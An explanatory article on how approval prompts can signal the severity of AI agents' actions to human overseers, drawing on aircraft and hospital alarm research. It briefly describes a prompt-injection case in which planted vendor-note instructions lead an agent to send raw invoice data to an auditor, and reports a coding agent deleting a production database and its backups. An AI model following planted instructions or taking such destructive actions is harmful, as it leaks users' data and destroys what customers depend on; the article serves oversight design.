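# How to Signal the Severity of AI Actions to Human Overseers

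## What a severity signal must get across

An AI agent is a computer program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, changing databases and sending messages. It often takes many steps that nobody laid out in advance. Some of those steps are hard or impossible to undo, and developers cannot find all the bad ones by testing beforehand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents are flexible by design, so no list of their possible action sequences can be complete. Many agents therefore stop before certain actions and ask a person to approve or refuse them. This request is called an approval prompt, and the person who can approve, refuse or stop the action is the overseer. The overseer is usually the user who gave the agent the task and now also has to check its work.

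A severity signal is anything in the request that shows the overseer how bad the result could be, such as a word, a colour, a sound, the layout of the screen or a forced delay before the button works. Some prompts contain few or no such signals. The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows a typical prompt. It has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program for typing commands to a computer), the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, the line "This command requires approval" and a question whether to proceed. The overseer can answer yes, yes without being asked again for commands of this kind, yes with a switch to automatic review, or no. The prompt doesn't indicate how much harm the command could do. The overseer can also infer little from the fact that a prompt appeared. Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands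 without asking, but in its manual mode it stops for any command that is longer than 10,000 characters or that it cannot fully parse, even if the command is harmless.

Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in an automatic mode instead, in which a model called a classifier reviews actions and permits or blocks them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by the finding that users approve 97 per cent of prompts and that paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands planted among them. Prompts return when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

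### Four actions of a coding agent

Four actions bring out most of the difficulties, and the letters (a) to (d) will stand for them from here on.

- (a) The agent deletes a project's dependency folder with `rm -rf node_modules`. The command erases a folder and everything in it without a second question, which is why it looks alarming. But the folder holds only packages of other people's code, and one more command downloads them again. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, counts it among the false-alarm traps in a test set of 125 agent actions.
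- (b) The agent runs `git reset --hard`, which can return the project's files to the last version saved in its history. Any edits made since then disappear. If there were none, nothing is lost. The text of the command is the same in both cases, and for this reason Anthropic's classifier sees the current state of the files before it judges such a command.
- (c) A user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the outside auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The example comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. What makes the action forbidden happened several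 steps earlier.
- (d) The agent deletes rows from a production database, the live one that customers depend on. In April 2026 a coding agent went further. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the whole database of a rental management platform and all its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The hosting service accepted the deletion as a single call with no confirmation step, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports.

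An overseer who went by looks would stop (a) and wave (c) through.

### Severity, likelihood and urgency

Severity is how much harm an action would do if it went wrong, including how far the harm reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Anthropic used such a scale when it had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace scored 0, a deletion like (d) scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A separate scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that an order from the user did not lower a deletion's severity score.

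Likelihood is how probable the harm is, and urgency is how soon someone must respond to prevent it. They are easy to confuse with severity because all three are high in an emergency such as a house fire, but they often differ for an agent's actions. Suppose an agent proposes changing the structure of a production database during next week's maintenance window, after two clean rehearsals on a copy. Severity is high because a failure could destroy customer records, but failure is improbable and nobody has to answer today, so likelihood and urgency are low. Now suppose the agent wants to upgrade the tool that formats the code. Only likelihood is high, since the upgrade will almost certainly disturb the spacing in a few files, but one command can fix them at any time. Finally, suppose the agent is downloading a test file from a link that expires in sixty seconds. Urgency is high, but likelihood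 and severity are low because the agent will very probably finish in time and can request a new link if it doesn't.

Public warning systems have rules that keep urgency, severity and certainty separate. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a technical standard for messages about floods, fires and similar dangers, requires a field for each. Urgency runs from "Immediate" through "Expected" (respond within the hour) and "Future" to "Past". Severity runs from "Extreme" to "Minor". Certainty has a level for what has already happened or is under way, followed by "Likely" (a probability above roughly 50 per cent), "Possible" (below that) and "Unlikely" (close to zero). Each field also allows "Unknown", an option that risk labels could well copy. The separation is not complete, because the standard defines "Moderate" severity as a possible threat to life or property, and "possible" describes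 likelihood. A single red label on an approval prompt mixes the three far more, because the overseer cannot tell whether red means that the harm would be severe, that it is likely or that the decision is urgent.

### When approval is reasonable

Write p for the likelihood of harm, H for its size, and B for the expected benefit of letting the action go ahead. The expected loss is p × H, and approval is reasonable when

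B > p × H.

Dividing both sides by H shows that the overseer should approve only while p is below B/H. Suppose the reset in (b) would save ten minutes of untangling. If those files might hold two working days of unsaved edits, about 960 minutes, then B/H is roughly 1 per cent, and the overseer should be 99 per cent sure that the edits are safe elsewhere before approving. If only twenty minutes of work are at stake, the overseer need only be half sure.

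Usually the overseer also has some evidence, such as the text of the command. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling a danger from a harmless background when the evidence is imperfect, supplies the matching rule. In the version that Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out, an observer should treat a case as dangerous once the evidence is more than β times as probable under danger as under harmlessness. In the terms used here,

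β = (1 − p)/p × B/H,

where p is the share of actions that are dangerous, B is what the overseer gives up by refusing a harmless one, and H is the net loss from approving a dangerous one. Let one action in a hundred be dangerous. If H is 50 times B, β comes to about 2, and the overseer should want evidence pointing to danger by two to one before refusing. If H is 500 times B, β is about 0.2, and the overseer should refuse unless the evidence points to safety by five to one. A severity signal ought to produce exactly this shift. It says nothing about whether the action will go wrong, only how much reassurance to demand.

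The same arithmetic determines when an agent should interrupt a person. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to letting a catastrophic action run unreviewed and a penalty of 1 to sending any action, catastrophic or safe, to a person. If an action must be either catastrophic or safe, asking has the lower expected penalty once the chance of catastrophe passes 2 per cent. On Turan's deliberately hard test set, the best policy under these penalties was to ask about nearly every action. Turan concedes that the 50 is a choice and that a smaller number would give a different answer.

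The rule has limits. The overseer can only guess at p and H. The harm may fall on other people, such as the customers in (d), so H has to include their losses. The rule also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a company as no worse than the certain loss of a thousandth of it, and few owners would agree. The overseer often has options besides approving or refusing right away. An overseer who saves the edits before the reset, or copies the database before the deletion, reduces H to almost nothing and can then approve.

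### From the real harm to the decision

An assessor, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a model, first rates how severe an action is. The interface then presents that rating on screen or through sound, and the overseer perceives the signal and decides how to respond. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

An assessor that looks only at the pending action will rate (c) as harmless, because the evidence is in the file's history. Even with full information, reviewers can disagree about severity. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Simulated reviewers are only a rough guide to human ones, but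 the result suggests that "real severity" depends partly on how much risk a person or an organisation will tolerate.

A sound rating can then be lost when it is encoded as a signal. If (a) scores 0 and (d) scores 7, but both prompts carry the same line about requiring approval, the rating never reaches the overseer. At the next stage, the overseer may not notice the label, or may be unable to tell the highest of several warning tones from the second highest. Signals that people meet repeatedly without consequence also lose their effect, which psychologists call habituation. Experiments on urgency mapping, the design of signals whose perceived urgency rises and falls with the real urgency, test this stage almost in isolation. Finally, an overseer can understand that a command deletes live customer data and still approve it, because of a deadline or because of approval fatigue, in which someone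 who has approved many prompts stops examining them. A bad approval does not by itself show which stage failed, and each stage needs a different fix.

Calibration is how closely the severity a signal conveys matches the actual severity over many cases. It mainly tests the rating and the encoding. Discriminability is how reliably people can tell one level of a signal from another, which is a matter of perception. A signal can have either without the other. For example, four distinct colours may be assigned to the wrong actions, or correct ratings may be shown in four similar shades of orange. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell two classes apart by d′, the distance between their averages in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the observer is guessing.

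The same measure applies to assessors. Douer and Meyer's better classification system had a d′ of 2.3, meaning it flagged 87 per cent of defective items and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of sound ones. In their experiment 40 per cent of items were defective, so 82 per cent of its warnings were true. That share, the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the danger is. If only one item in a hundred were defective, about 6 per cent of the same system's warnings would be true. Dangerous actions are presumably rare in ordinary coding work, so even a good assessor can give far more false warnings than true ones.

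Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a signal warns, from reliance, which is not checking when the signal stays silent or reads "low". Refusing (a) because the label is red is too much compliance, and sending the file in (c) because there is no label is too much reliance. False alarms reduce compliance and missed dangers reduce reliance, according to the research that Drnec, Marathe and colleagues review in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016).

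People can also give a good signal too little weight. Douer and Meyer had 60 students sort rectangles into "intact" and "defective" by length, with a red or green square as advice. Students who were poor at the task and had the better advice system should have shifted their length cutoff by 3.9 standard deviations between red and green cases, but they shifted it by only 2.0. The students were working for small rewards, so the stakes were low, but they had 50 practice trials with feedback on each, which is more than most overseers get.

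### Alarms and approval prompts

Most of the evidence on severity signals comes from alarms, which are a different kind of message from an agent's request for permission. ISA-18.2 is the alarm standard for process industries such as refineries and chemical plants. According to *Alarm Management*, by the engineering consultancy exida, an alarm under that standard indicates to an operator a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Exida's *when is an alarm not an alarm* uses the word "prompt" for a notification that needs a timely response but belongs to normal operation, and its example is the granting of a specific authorization. An agent's request fits that description almost exactly.

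An alarm and an approval prompt differ most in what happens when nobody responds. The harm continues if an alarm is ignored, but if an approval prompt is ignored, the agent waits and the harm never begins. Most approval prompts are therefore hardly urgent, however severe the action. Alarms are meant to prompt a fast reaction, but the fast reaction to an approval prompt is to press yes, so a sound that gets a nurse to a bedside quickly might lead an overseer to approve an action by mistake. The nurse can also check the patient, whereas the overseer in (c) has to judge an action that hasn't happened yet, using only the request and the record of earlier steps.

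The term "false alarm" must be used carefully for the same reason. An alarm that sounds when nothing is wrong is an error, whereas a prompt about a harmless action is correct because the rules required permission. But the overseer may learn from either one that such signals never matter. Findings about how well people tell alarm levels apart, and how frequent false alarms affect them, should therefore apply to prompts fairly well, but findings about response speed apply poorly.

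Agents can also set off true alarms, when a monitor reports an action already under way and the overseer can still stop it. Such an alarm helps only if the harm happens slowly enough for the overseer to step in. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, barely long enough to read a warning, so only a prompt before the first command could have saved the data.

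## The Plymouth experiments on how urgent a warning sounds

Much of the research on urgency in sound goes back to complaints from airline pilots. By the early 1980s some aircraft had as many as sixteen warning sounds on the flight deck, and most were too loud. Roy Patterson, a hearing researcher in Cambridge, wrote *Guidelines for auditory warning systems on civil aircraft* for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority in 1982. He calculated that the horns of a Boeing 727 had about 100 times the acoustic power at which a warning becomes too loud. When a crew knew that a routine manoeuvre would set off such a warning, one of them might sit with a finger over the cancel button. On aircraft with many warnings, a few low-priority alerts, such as the one for an incoming radio call, also pulsed faster than the warnings that demanded immediate action, and so sounded more urgent.

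### Pulses, bursts and warnings

Patterson proposed building every warning from pulses of sound lasting 100 to 150 milliseconds, each with a rounded start and end so that it doesn't startle anyone. Several pulses in a fixed rhythm make a burst. In one example from the guidelines, the burst for an unsafe undercarriage has four evenly spaced pulses followed by two at irregular intervals. The full warning is a series of bursts with a spoken message among them, and the silences between bursts give the crew time to talk.

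The crew can identify the fault from the warning's rhythm and the sound inside the pulse, and its urgency from the spacing of the first four pulses. The undercarriage warning starts at moderate urgency and then falls back to a slower, quieter version. If the crew hasn't dealt with the fault after a while, the warning returns at full volume with no gaps between the first pulses.

Loudness could convey little of a warning's urgency. Patterson wanted warnings at least 15 decibels above the level at which they just become audible over the background noise. Beyond about 25 decibels, extra loudness annoyed the crew and disrupted their talk without making the warning easier to detect. That left a range of only about 10 decibels, so Patterson relied mainly on timing. Rounded pulses more than 300 milliseconds apart do not sound urgent at moderate loudness, and they sound steadily more urgent as the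 gaps shrink below that. Patterson did not say how much more urgent, so designers had to find the exact gaps by experiment for each new warning. They also could not work out whether a slightly higher pitch would add as much urgency as a slightly faster pulse.

### Which properties make a sound urgent

Psychologists at Polytechnic South West in Plymouth, now the University of Plymouth, took up that question. Their goal was urgency mapping, and *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings* (Hellier and Edworthy, 1999) later reviewed the group's studies of it. In *Improving auditory warning design* (Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis, 1991), listeners heard single bursts of sound that differed in a few properties at a time. They ranked the bursts by urgency and then rated each from 0 to 100.

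One series of experiments varied the pulse's fundamental frequency (the lowest component of a regular tone, usually heard as its pitch), the harmonics above it, how the pulse swells and fades, and whether some harmonics start late. All four had clear and consistent effects. Pulses sounded more urgent when their pitch was higher or their harmonics were irregular, meaning not at whole-number multiples of the fundamental. A second series varied the speed, rhythm, pitch range and melody of the burst. Bursts sounded more urgent when they were faster, repeated their pattern more often or sped up towards the end. They sounded less urgent when they slowed down, and slightly less urgent when syncopation shifted pulses off the regular beat.

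Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis then used these results to make 13 new warnings, predicted their order of urgency and had people judge them. The predicted and measured orders correlated strongly. A French group, Guillaume, Drake and colleagues, later repeated the exercise in *Perception of Urgency and Alarm Design* with 13 sequences synthesised by the Plymouth rules. These ranged from a fast, high sequence with a pulse every 150 milliseconds and random harmonics to a slow, falling one with a pulse every 550 milliseconds and regular harmonics. Predicted and judged urgency correlated at 0.94, which is good support for the rules. However, most of the properties rose together in the French set, so the result is little help in predicting how listeners would judge a sound that is fast but low.

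These correlations also describe listeners in general, and individuals can hear a different order. Brock, Ballas and McFarlane (2005), in *Encoding Urgency in Legacy Audio Alerting Systems*, redesigned the alerts of a US Navy workstation that could only switch a buzzer on and off. They composed five bursts that differed only in timing and had ten people rank them by urgency. The combined ranking correlated at 0.9 with the predicted order, but agreement among the ten, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was only 0.27. Signals that are in the right order on average may therefore still mislead many individual overseers.

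### Stevens's power law

Knowing that faster pulses sound more urgent does not tell a designer how much faster to make them. In 1957 the psychologist S. S. Stevens had proposed that the strength of a sensation grows as a power of the physical quantity that causes it. For warnings, the law reads

perceived urgency = k × Sⁿ.

S is the physical quantity, such as the number of pulses per second. The constant k only sets the units. The exponent n determines how quickly urgency grows with S. Doubling S doubles the urgency if n is 1, less than doubles it if n is smaller, and more than doubles it if n is larger. *Effects of Synthesized Voice Warning Parameters on Perceived Urgency* (Park and Jang, 1999) gives two extreme exponents from other senses, 0.33 for brightness and 3.5 for an electric shock to the fingertip. Light has to be about eight times as intense to look twice as bright, whereas a current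 only 22 per cent stronger feels twice as strong.

To find n, experimenters use magnitude estimation. People give each sound a number, and a sound that seems twice as urgent should get twice the number. If the law holds, a plot of the logarithm of these numbers against the logarithm of S is a straight line, and its slope is n. Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, had twelve students rate bursts of 200-millisecond pulses in this way. For the number of times a two-pulse pattern repeats, they obtained

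perceived urgency = 22.13 × repetitions^0.69,

which puts a single pattern at about 22 and six of them at about 76 on the 0 to 100 scale. The line accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the average ratings.

*Improving auditory warning design* (Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis, 1993), a sequel to the 1991 paper with the same main title, measured how perceived urgency changes with speed, fundamental frequency, repetition and inharmonicity (the irregularity of the harmonics). The exponent was 1.35 for speed and 0.502 for repetition. According to Brock and colleagues, these were the study's two largest exponents, so those for fundamental frequency and inharmonicity were below 0.502.

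Doubling the perceived urgency means multiplying S by some factor f for which fⁿ = 2, whatever k is. The factor is therefore 2^(1/n).

| Property | Study | Exponent n | Factor that doubles urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hellier and colleagues, 1993 | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| Repetitions | Hellier and Edworthy, 1989 | 0.69 | 2.7 |
| Speed | Hellier and Edworthy, 1989 | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| Repetitions | Hellier and colleagues, 1993 | 0.502 | 4.0 |
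| Fundamental frequency, inharmonicity | Hellier and colleagues, 1993 | below 0.502 | above 4.0 |
| Length of burst | Hellier and Edworthy, 1989 | 0.49 | 4.1 |

By the 1993 exponent for speed, a burst with a pulse starting every 400 milliseconds would sound twice as urgent with one every 240 milliseconds, and four times as urgent with one every 143 milliseconds. A pulse of 125 milliseconds, near the optimum in Patterson's guidelines, still fits in that interval. The next doubling would need a pulse every 86 milliseconds, which would make the pulses overlap, so speeding up this burst can double its urgency only twice.

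In practice, repetition can double the urgency only once. Going from one pattern to four doubles it, and the next doubling takes sixteen. In the 1989 experiments one pattern lasted about 0.4 seconds, so four take 1.6 seconds and sixteen take more than 6, but Hellier and Edworthy had capped their bursts at 2.5 seconds. The listener also has to wait for the burst to end before knowing how many patterns it contains. Pitch is also limited. With an exponent below 0.502, it must rise more than fourfold to double the urgency, and the average pitches of the French group's 13 sequences, from 175 to 600 hertz, differ by a factor of only 3.4.

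The two exponents for speed should be treated with caution because one is more than twice the other, even though both come from the same laboratory. If the 1989 figure were right, doubling the perceived urgency just once would take the pulses from 400 milliseconds apart to 128 and use up almost the whole range. The rating method may partly explain the difference. The 1989 scale stopped at 100, which could have squeezed together the ratings of the most urgent bursts. Hellier (1991) compared several rating methods in a doctoral thesis, *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, and recommended either letting listeners choose their own range of numbers or having them match urgency to something they perceive with another sense, such as the length of a line.

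Some people also find proportional judgements hard. Park and Jang first had 24 students match numbers to the lengths of lines and draw lines to match numbers. Four could not keep the proportions and took no further part. The other twenty rated warnings in synthesised speech. Speaking rate and pitch both affected how urgent the warnings sounded, and native and non-native speakers of English responded differently to pitch. An exponent measured with one laboratory's students is therefore a poor basis for another product's warnings. The order of the signals and the rough distances between them are safer to use than the exact values.

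### Adding properties together

Real signals combine several properties, and a designer would like to be able to add their effects. Hellier and colleagues tested whether this works, using 27 bursts that covered every combination of three speeds, three numbers of repetitions and three pitches. They chose the values so that each step up in a property should raise perceived urgency by 30 per cent. By the exponents above, that requires pulses 21 per cent faster or 69 per cent more repetitions. If the properties were interchangeable, a burst with high speed, high repetition and low pitch should sound as urgent as one with high speed and medium values of the other two.

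The overall order was close to the prediction, but the properties were not interchangeable. Pitch moved the ratings over a much wider range than speed or repetition did, although its exponent was the smallest of the three. Hellier and colleagues suggest that the properties may differ in kind, or that a step may use up more of the usable range of one property than of another. The step sizes fit the second explanation. Because its exponent was so low, pitch had to rise by more than 69 per cent at each step, and by a factor of more than 2.8 from low to high, while speed rose by a factor of less than 1.5. Listeners comparing the bursts side by side may have just noticed the big jumps in pitch.

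Designers of an approval prompt therefore have to test the finished combinations of colour, word and delay, because they cannot measure the effect of each separately and add up the results.

### Do urgent sounds bring better responses?

Because a warning has to change what people do, and ratings of urgency only record their opinions, several groups timed people's responses to more and less urgent sounds while they were busy with another task. *The perceived urgency and detection time of multi-tone and frequency-modulated warning signals* (Haas, 1993) found that louder signals sounded more urgent and drew faster responses in machinery noise. Shorter gaps between pulses raised perceived urgency but did not speed up responses. In a 1995 study of the same properties by Haas and Casali, pulses lasted 350 milliseconds and the average response came after about 450, so people were pressing the button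 before they could hear any rhythm.

*Evaluating Warning Sound Urgency With Reaction Times* (Suied, Susini and McAdams, 2008) avoided this problem by using pulses of only 20 milliseconds. Thirteen people pressed the space bar whenever they heard a burst, while they either followed a moving target with a mouse or watched a computer do it. One burst had a pulse every 100 milliseconds and the other every 300. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the fast burst 0.7 for urgency and the slow one 0.2. They responded to the fast burst only 10 milliseconds sooner (after 396 milliseconds instead of 406 when they were using the mouse). A second experiment, in which both bursts sounded equally loud, found nearly the same difference.

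The results for larger sets of warnings are mixed. *A psychophysiological evaluation of the perceived urgency of auditory warning signals*, by Burt, Bartolome and colleagues, describes a similar test that a NASA team ran with three warnings and a tracking task. Suied and colleagues report that response times did not differ significantly between levels of urgency. Later authors disagree about the urgency ratings. Suied and colleagues write that the Plymouth rules still worked under a heavy workload, while Guillaume and colleagues write that the workload greatly impaired the perception of urgency.

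In *The Relationship between Task Performance, Reaction Time, and Perceived Urgency*, the Plymouth group (Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues, 2000) first found that people tracking a target responded faster to a highly urgent warning than to a medium or low one. In a second experiment, each warning was the cue for an addition task, and its urgency either matched the difficulty of the task or didn't. The most urgent warnings again brought faster responses, but a mismatch made performance worse in some conditions. Of the group's experiments, this one is the most like an approval prompt, because people had to think after the signal instead of just pressing a key. An overseer gains nothing from pressing a button ten milliseconds sooner, but may well decide less well if an alarming signal comes with a trivial decision, such as an urgent tone for deleting the dependency folder in (a). Addition is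 very different from judging a command, though, so the result may not carry over.

### Learned meaning

The Plymouth rules treat urgency as a property of the sound. Guillaume and colleagues objected that people who know an alarm also respond to what it means. Besides the 13 synthetic sequences, they tested 35 real alarms recorded on military aircraft. One group of listeners judged only how different the sounds were from one another, and another group also judged how urgent they were. The researchers drew a map from each set of judgements, placing similar sounds close together. For the synthetic sounds, the main dimension of the two maps correlated at 0.95, so people who judged urgency used much the same acoustic differences as people who judged dissimilarity. For the real alarms, the correlation fell to 0.56, and some alarms that sounded alike received very different urgency ratings.

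Guillaume and colleagues concluded that some alarms evoke a mental picture of danger, which affects how urgent they sound more than their acoustics do. For example, listeners rated alternating tones as especially urgent, and these resemble the two-tone sirens of many European emergency vehicles. But the researchers inferred the role of learning from differences in urgency that they could not explain by acoustics. The real alarms also varied much more than the synthetic ones, and included continuous tones and sweeps. In addition, people judging urgency may have attended to different acoustic features from people judging dissimilarity.

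A more direct test is to compare people who have learned a set of alarms with people who haven't. Arrabito, Mondor and Kent, in *Perceived Urgency of Non-Verbal Auditory Alarms in the CH146 Griffon Helicopter*, played five of the helicopter's alarms to 25 of its pilots and 50 people who were not pilots. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Both rated the emergency locator transmitter the most urgent. The alarm for flying below a preset altitude tied for least urgent with the tone for an encrypted radio message. Pilots who considered a situation more urgent did not tend to rate its alarm as sounding more urgent.

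Training had no effect on the ratings, but this does not rule out a role for learned meaning, because the researchers had asked everyone to judge the sounds by their acoustic properties alone and had not told them what the alarms were for. The experiment therefore shows that pilots can set meaning aside when asked to. In the air they would have no reason to, and a pilot who recognises the altitude alarm presumably takes it seriously however mild it sounds.

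Urgency mapping can still help, because learned meaning is useful only to people who have learned it and can recall it under pressure. Patterson reports that beginners quickly learned the first four to six of ten aircraft warnings and then slowed down markedly, and that they confused sounds with the same pulse rate even when their tones were quite different. Newcomers, and anyone hearing a rare alarm, may have only the acoustics to guide them. For everyone else, it makes sense to make the sound and its meaning agree. *A user-centred approach to the design and evaluation of auditory warning signals* (Edworthy and Stanton, 1995) accordingly describes a design procedure that tests urgency mapping and, separately, whether a sound suits its meaning, how easily people learn it and whether they recognise it later.

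Learned meaning is likely to matter even more for approval prompts. Programmers know `rm -rf` as a dangerous command, so the request in (a) already seems urgent before the interface adds any signal, and a mild label would have to counteract that impression.

### Scaling a signal before using it

The method carries over to other media better than the exponents do. Later researchers have scaled warning words and colours in much the same way. A designer who wants three priority levels for approval prompts can start with a dozen candidate signals and show them in random order to people like the future overseers, without revealing which level each is meant for. The Plymouth listeners judged urgency, but most approval prompts are not urgent, so overseers should instead rate how bad they would expect the result to be if the action went wrong.

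The designer then picks signals whose ratings lie well apart. Suppose a plain label averages 20, a coloured border 60 and a three-second delay before the button works 65. Overseers would take the border and the delay for the same level, even if the designer sees them as different. The spread of individual ratings matters as well as the average, as the Navy listeners showed. If a third of the people rate the "high" signal below the "medium" one, the interface has two usable levels, not three.

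A delay is a physical quantity, so an exponent can relate its length to perceived severity, and like repetition it can run out of usable range. If the exponent were 0.5, a designer who began with a delay of two seconds would need eight seconds to double the perceived severity and thirty-two to double it again, which few overseers would tolerate. The designer would then do better to use delay for a single step and mark the next level another way.

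After choosing the signals, the designer should collect severity ratings for the finished prompts, including their commands and descriptions, because the effects of the parts may not be additive and the text has its own associations. The designer should repeat the ratings after some weeks of real use, when overseers will have learned what usually follows each signal. They may no longer rate a red label as severe if it has mostly appeared before harmless deletions.

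## Hospital alarm sounds and the standard IEC 60601-1-8

In an operating room, monitors, pumps and warming devices can all sound alarms. The anaesthetist is often looking at the patient, so the sound itself has to convey whether a problem can wait. For decades manufacturers mostly tried to make alarms as loud and attention-grabbing as possible, and few checked whether the most urgent sounds were used for the most urgent problems.

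### Operating-room alarms before the standard

In an experiment published in 1991, 64 anaesthetists at a national conference rated how urgent ten common operating-room alarms sounded, and twelve senior anaesthetists rated how urgent the condition behind each alarm was. The two sets of ratings did not correlate. Ten alarms are too few to rule out a weak correlation, but a weak correlation would be little help to someone deciding whether to look up. The 64 anaesthetists also tried to name the monitor or condition behind each sound, and were right only 33 per cent of the time. Many anaesthetists found the alarms so irritating that they switched them off before operations, which may be why they didn't recognise the sounds.

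In a Canadian experiment published in 2003, eleven psychology students heard 13 alarms from two hospitals in Halifax, Nova Scotia, without knowing what the alarms were for. All the sounds were equally loud, and each student rated every alarm eight times on a scale from 1 to 10. The overheating alarm of a warm-air blanket, which rarely sounds and has little immediate clinical importance, had the highest average rating, 8.8. One anaesthesia machine's low-oxygen alarm averaged 3.1.

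The five equipment alarms scored 7.3 on average, and the eight patient-monitor alarms scored 4.0. An equipment fault can also kill, so this gap is less of a problem than it looks. For example, the Ritchie whistle, one of the five equipment alarms, sounds when an anaesthesia machine loses its oxygen supply, and its rating of 7.8 seems about right.

Three manufacturers had designed sets of alarms to express different priorities, and two of the sets failed to do so clearly. Datex's alarms for information, medium priority and high priority scored 2.7, 3.1 and 3.6. Dräger's medium and high alarms both scored 3.1. Only Hewlett-Packard's high-priority alarm stood out, at 7.1, but its low alarm (4.9) scored slightly above its medium one (4.5). With eleven listeners, the experiment could detect only differences of about two points, so the differences between Datex's alarms may be real, but they are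 too small to rely on.

The Datex alarms followed ISO 9703-2, an international standard of the time that set the number and spacing of the pulses. It also limited their pitch to between 150 and 1,000 hertz so that alarms would not frighten patients and families. The four alarms that the students found most urgent, including Hewlett-Packard's, were all at 2,600 hertz or higher. Manufacturers who followed the standard therefore gave up most of the range of pitch, which is a very effective cue. Datex relied mainly on the number of pulses, which is a slower cue.

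### How the standard assigns priority

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) replaced ISO 9703 with IEC 60601-1-8, a standard for alarms on nearly all electrical medical devices. Clinicians, engineers and applied psychologists developed the first edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2003). A second edition followed in 2006, with amendments in 2012 and 2020.

The standard sorts alarms into three priority levels by asking what could happen if nobody responds, and how soon.

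| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

"Immediate" harm can develop faster than anyone can usually correct the problem by hand. "Prompt" harm usually leaves enough time to correct it by hand, and "delayed" harm leaves more time.

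The grid's rows measure severity and its columns measure urgency. It doesn't account for likelihood. Because the grid combines two scales into one priority level, the same level can represent very different situations. A medium-priority alarm may mean a slowly developing threat to life or discomfort that is about to begin. This is tolerable in hospitals because a nurse who responds can examine the patient and find out which it is.

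The grid would need changing before anyone used it for approval prompts. Suppose an agent asks to switch off a company's nightly backups. The harm could be irreversible, but it comes only when someone needs a backup, perhaps months later, so the request gets medium priority. Deleting the dependency folder in (a) also gets medium priority, because it causes at most a minor nuisance but does so immediately. Delay justifies a lower priority in a hospital because staff keep watching the patient and the alarm system can raise the priority if things get worse. After an overseer approves the change to the backups, nobody may look at it again. A grid for agents should therefore use whether someone will notice the harm in time to undo it, instead of how soon the harm will start.

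The IEC left manufacturers and the committees for particular kinds of device to decide which conditions set off an alarm and which priority each condition gets. As a result, two monitors can follow the standard and still rank the same condition differently.

The standard is much more specific about how to present each level. A high-priority alarm plays five pulses, three and then two, twice in quick succession. Its light is red and flashes between 1.4 and 2.8 times a second. A medium-priority alarm has three slower pulses and a yellow light that flashes between 0.4 and 0.8 times a second. A low-priority alarm has one or two pulses and a steady yellow or cyan light. Someone who can't tell red from yellow can still distinguish high priority from medium by how fast the light flashes.

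### Eight melodies

An alarm's priority level indicates how fast a nurse should act but not what is wrong. In 2000 Block and colleagues proposed eight short melodies to identify the type of problem, and the IEC included a set of reserved melodies in the standard. One was a general alarm. The others indicated problems with the heart and circulation, ventilation, oxygen, temperature, drug delivery, the power supply, and artificial perfusion, in which a machine pumps the patient's blood.

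Every high-priority melody has the same rhythm and kind of pulse, so only the pitches differ. The medium-priority version is the first three notes. Some of the melodies were meant as memory aids. For example, the ventilation melody rises and falls like breathing, and the power-failure melody falls throughout. The temperature melody climbs five steps of the scale, and the oxygen melody descends five.

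Listeners thus had only one property to go by, although people can tell more things apart when they differ in several ways. Patterson's work on aircraft warnings had already shown that people risk confusing warnings that share a pulse rate. Yet the IEC published the melodies before researchers had studied whether anyone could learn them, according to *Updating an International Medical Device Standard* by Edworthy, McNeer and colleagues. Sanderson, Wee and Lacherez studied this in 2006, and related experiments followed in 2007 and 2008. People still struggled to tell the melodies apart after hearing them many times on more than one occasion. Musicians did better than other people, but hospitals can't rely on their staff having musical training. People easily learned only the general alarm, which repeats one note.

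*The recognizability and localizability of auditory alarms*, by Edworthy, Reid and colleagues, reports the clearest identification rates, from a later experiment at Plymouth. Forty-four people with no other task heard the melodies through headphones in a quiet room and picked the meaning of each from a list on a screen. After ten rounds they were still wrong more than half the time. In another Plymouth experiment, in 2014, people learned a random set of sounds, unrelated to the eight conditions, more easily than the melodies.

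Patterson, Edworthy and others had already designed a better set of alarms in 1986 for an earlier standard. Interested parties could phone a number to hear the sounds and give an opinion, and these opinions led to the proposal's rejection. In 2015, researchers compared the 1986 alarms with the IEC 60601-1-8 melodies in a laboratory test with nurses, and the older sounds did better.

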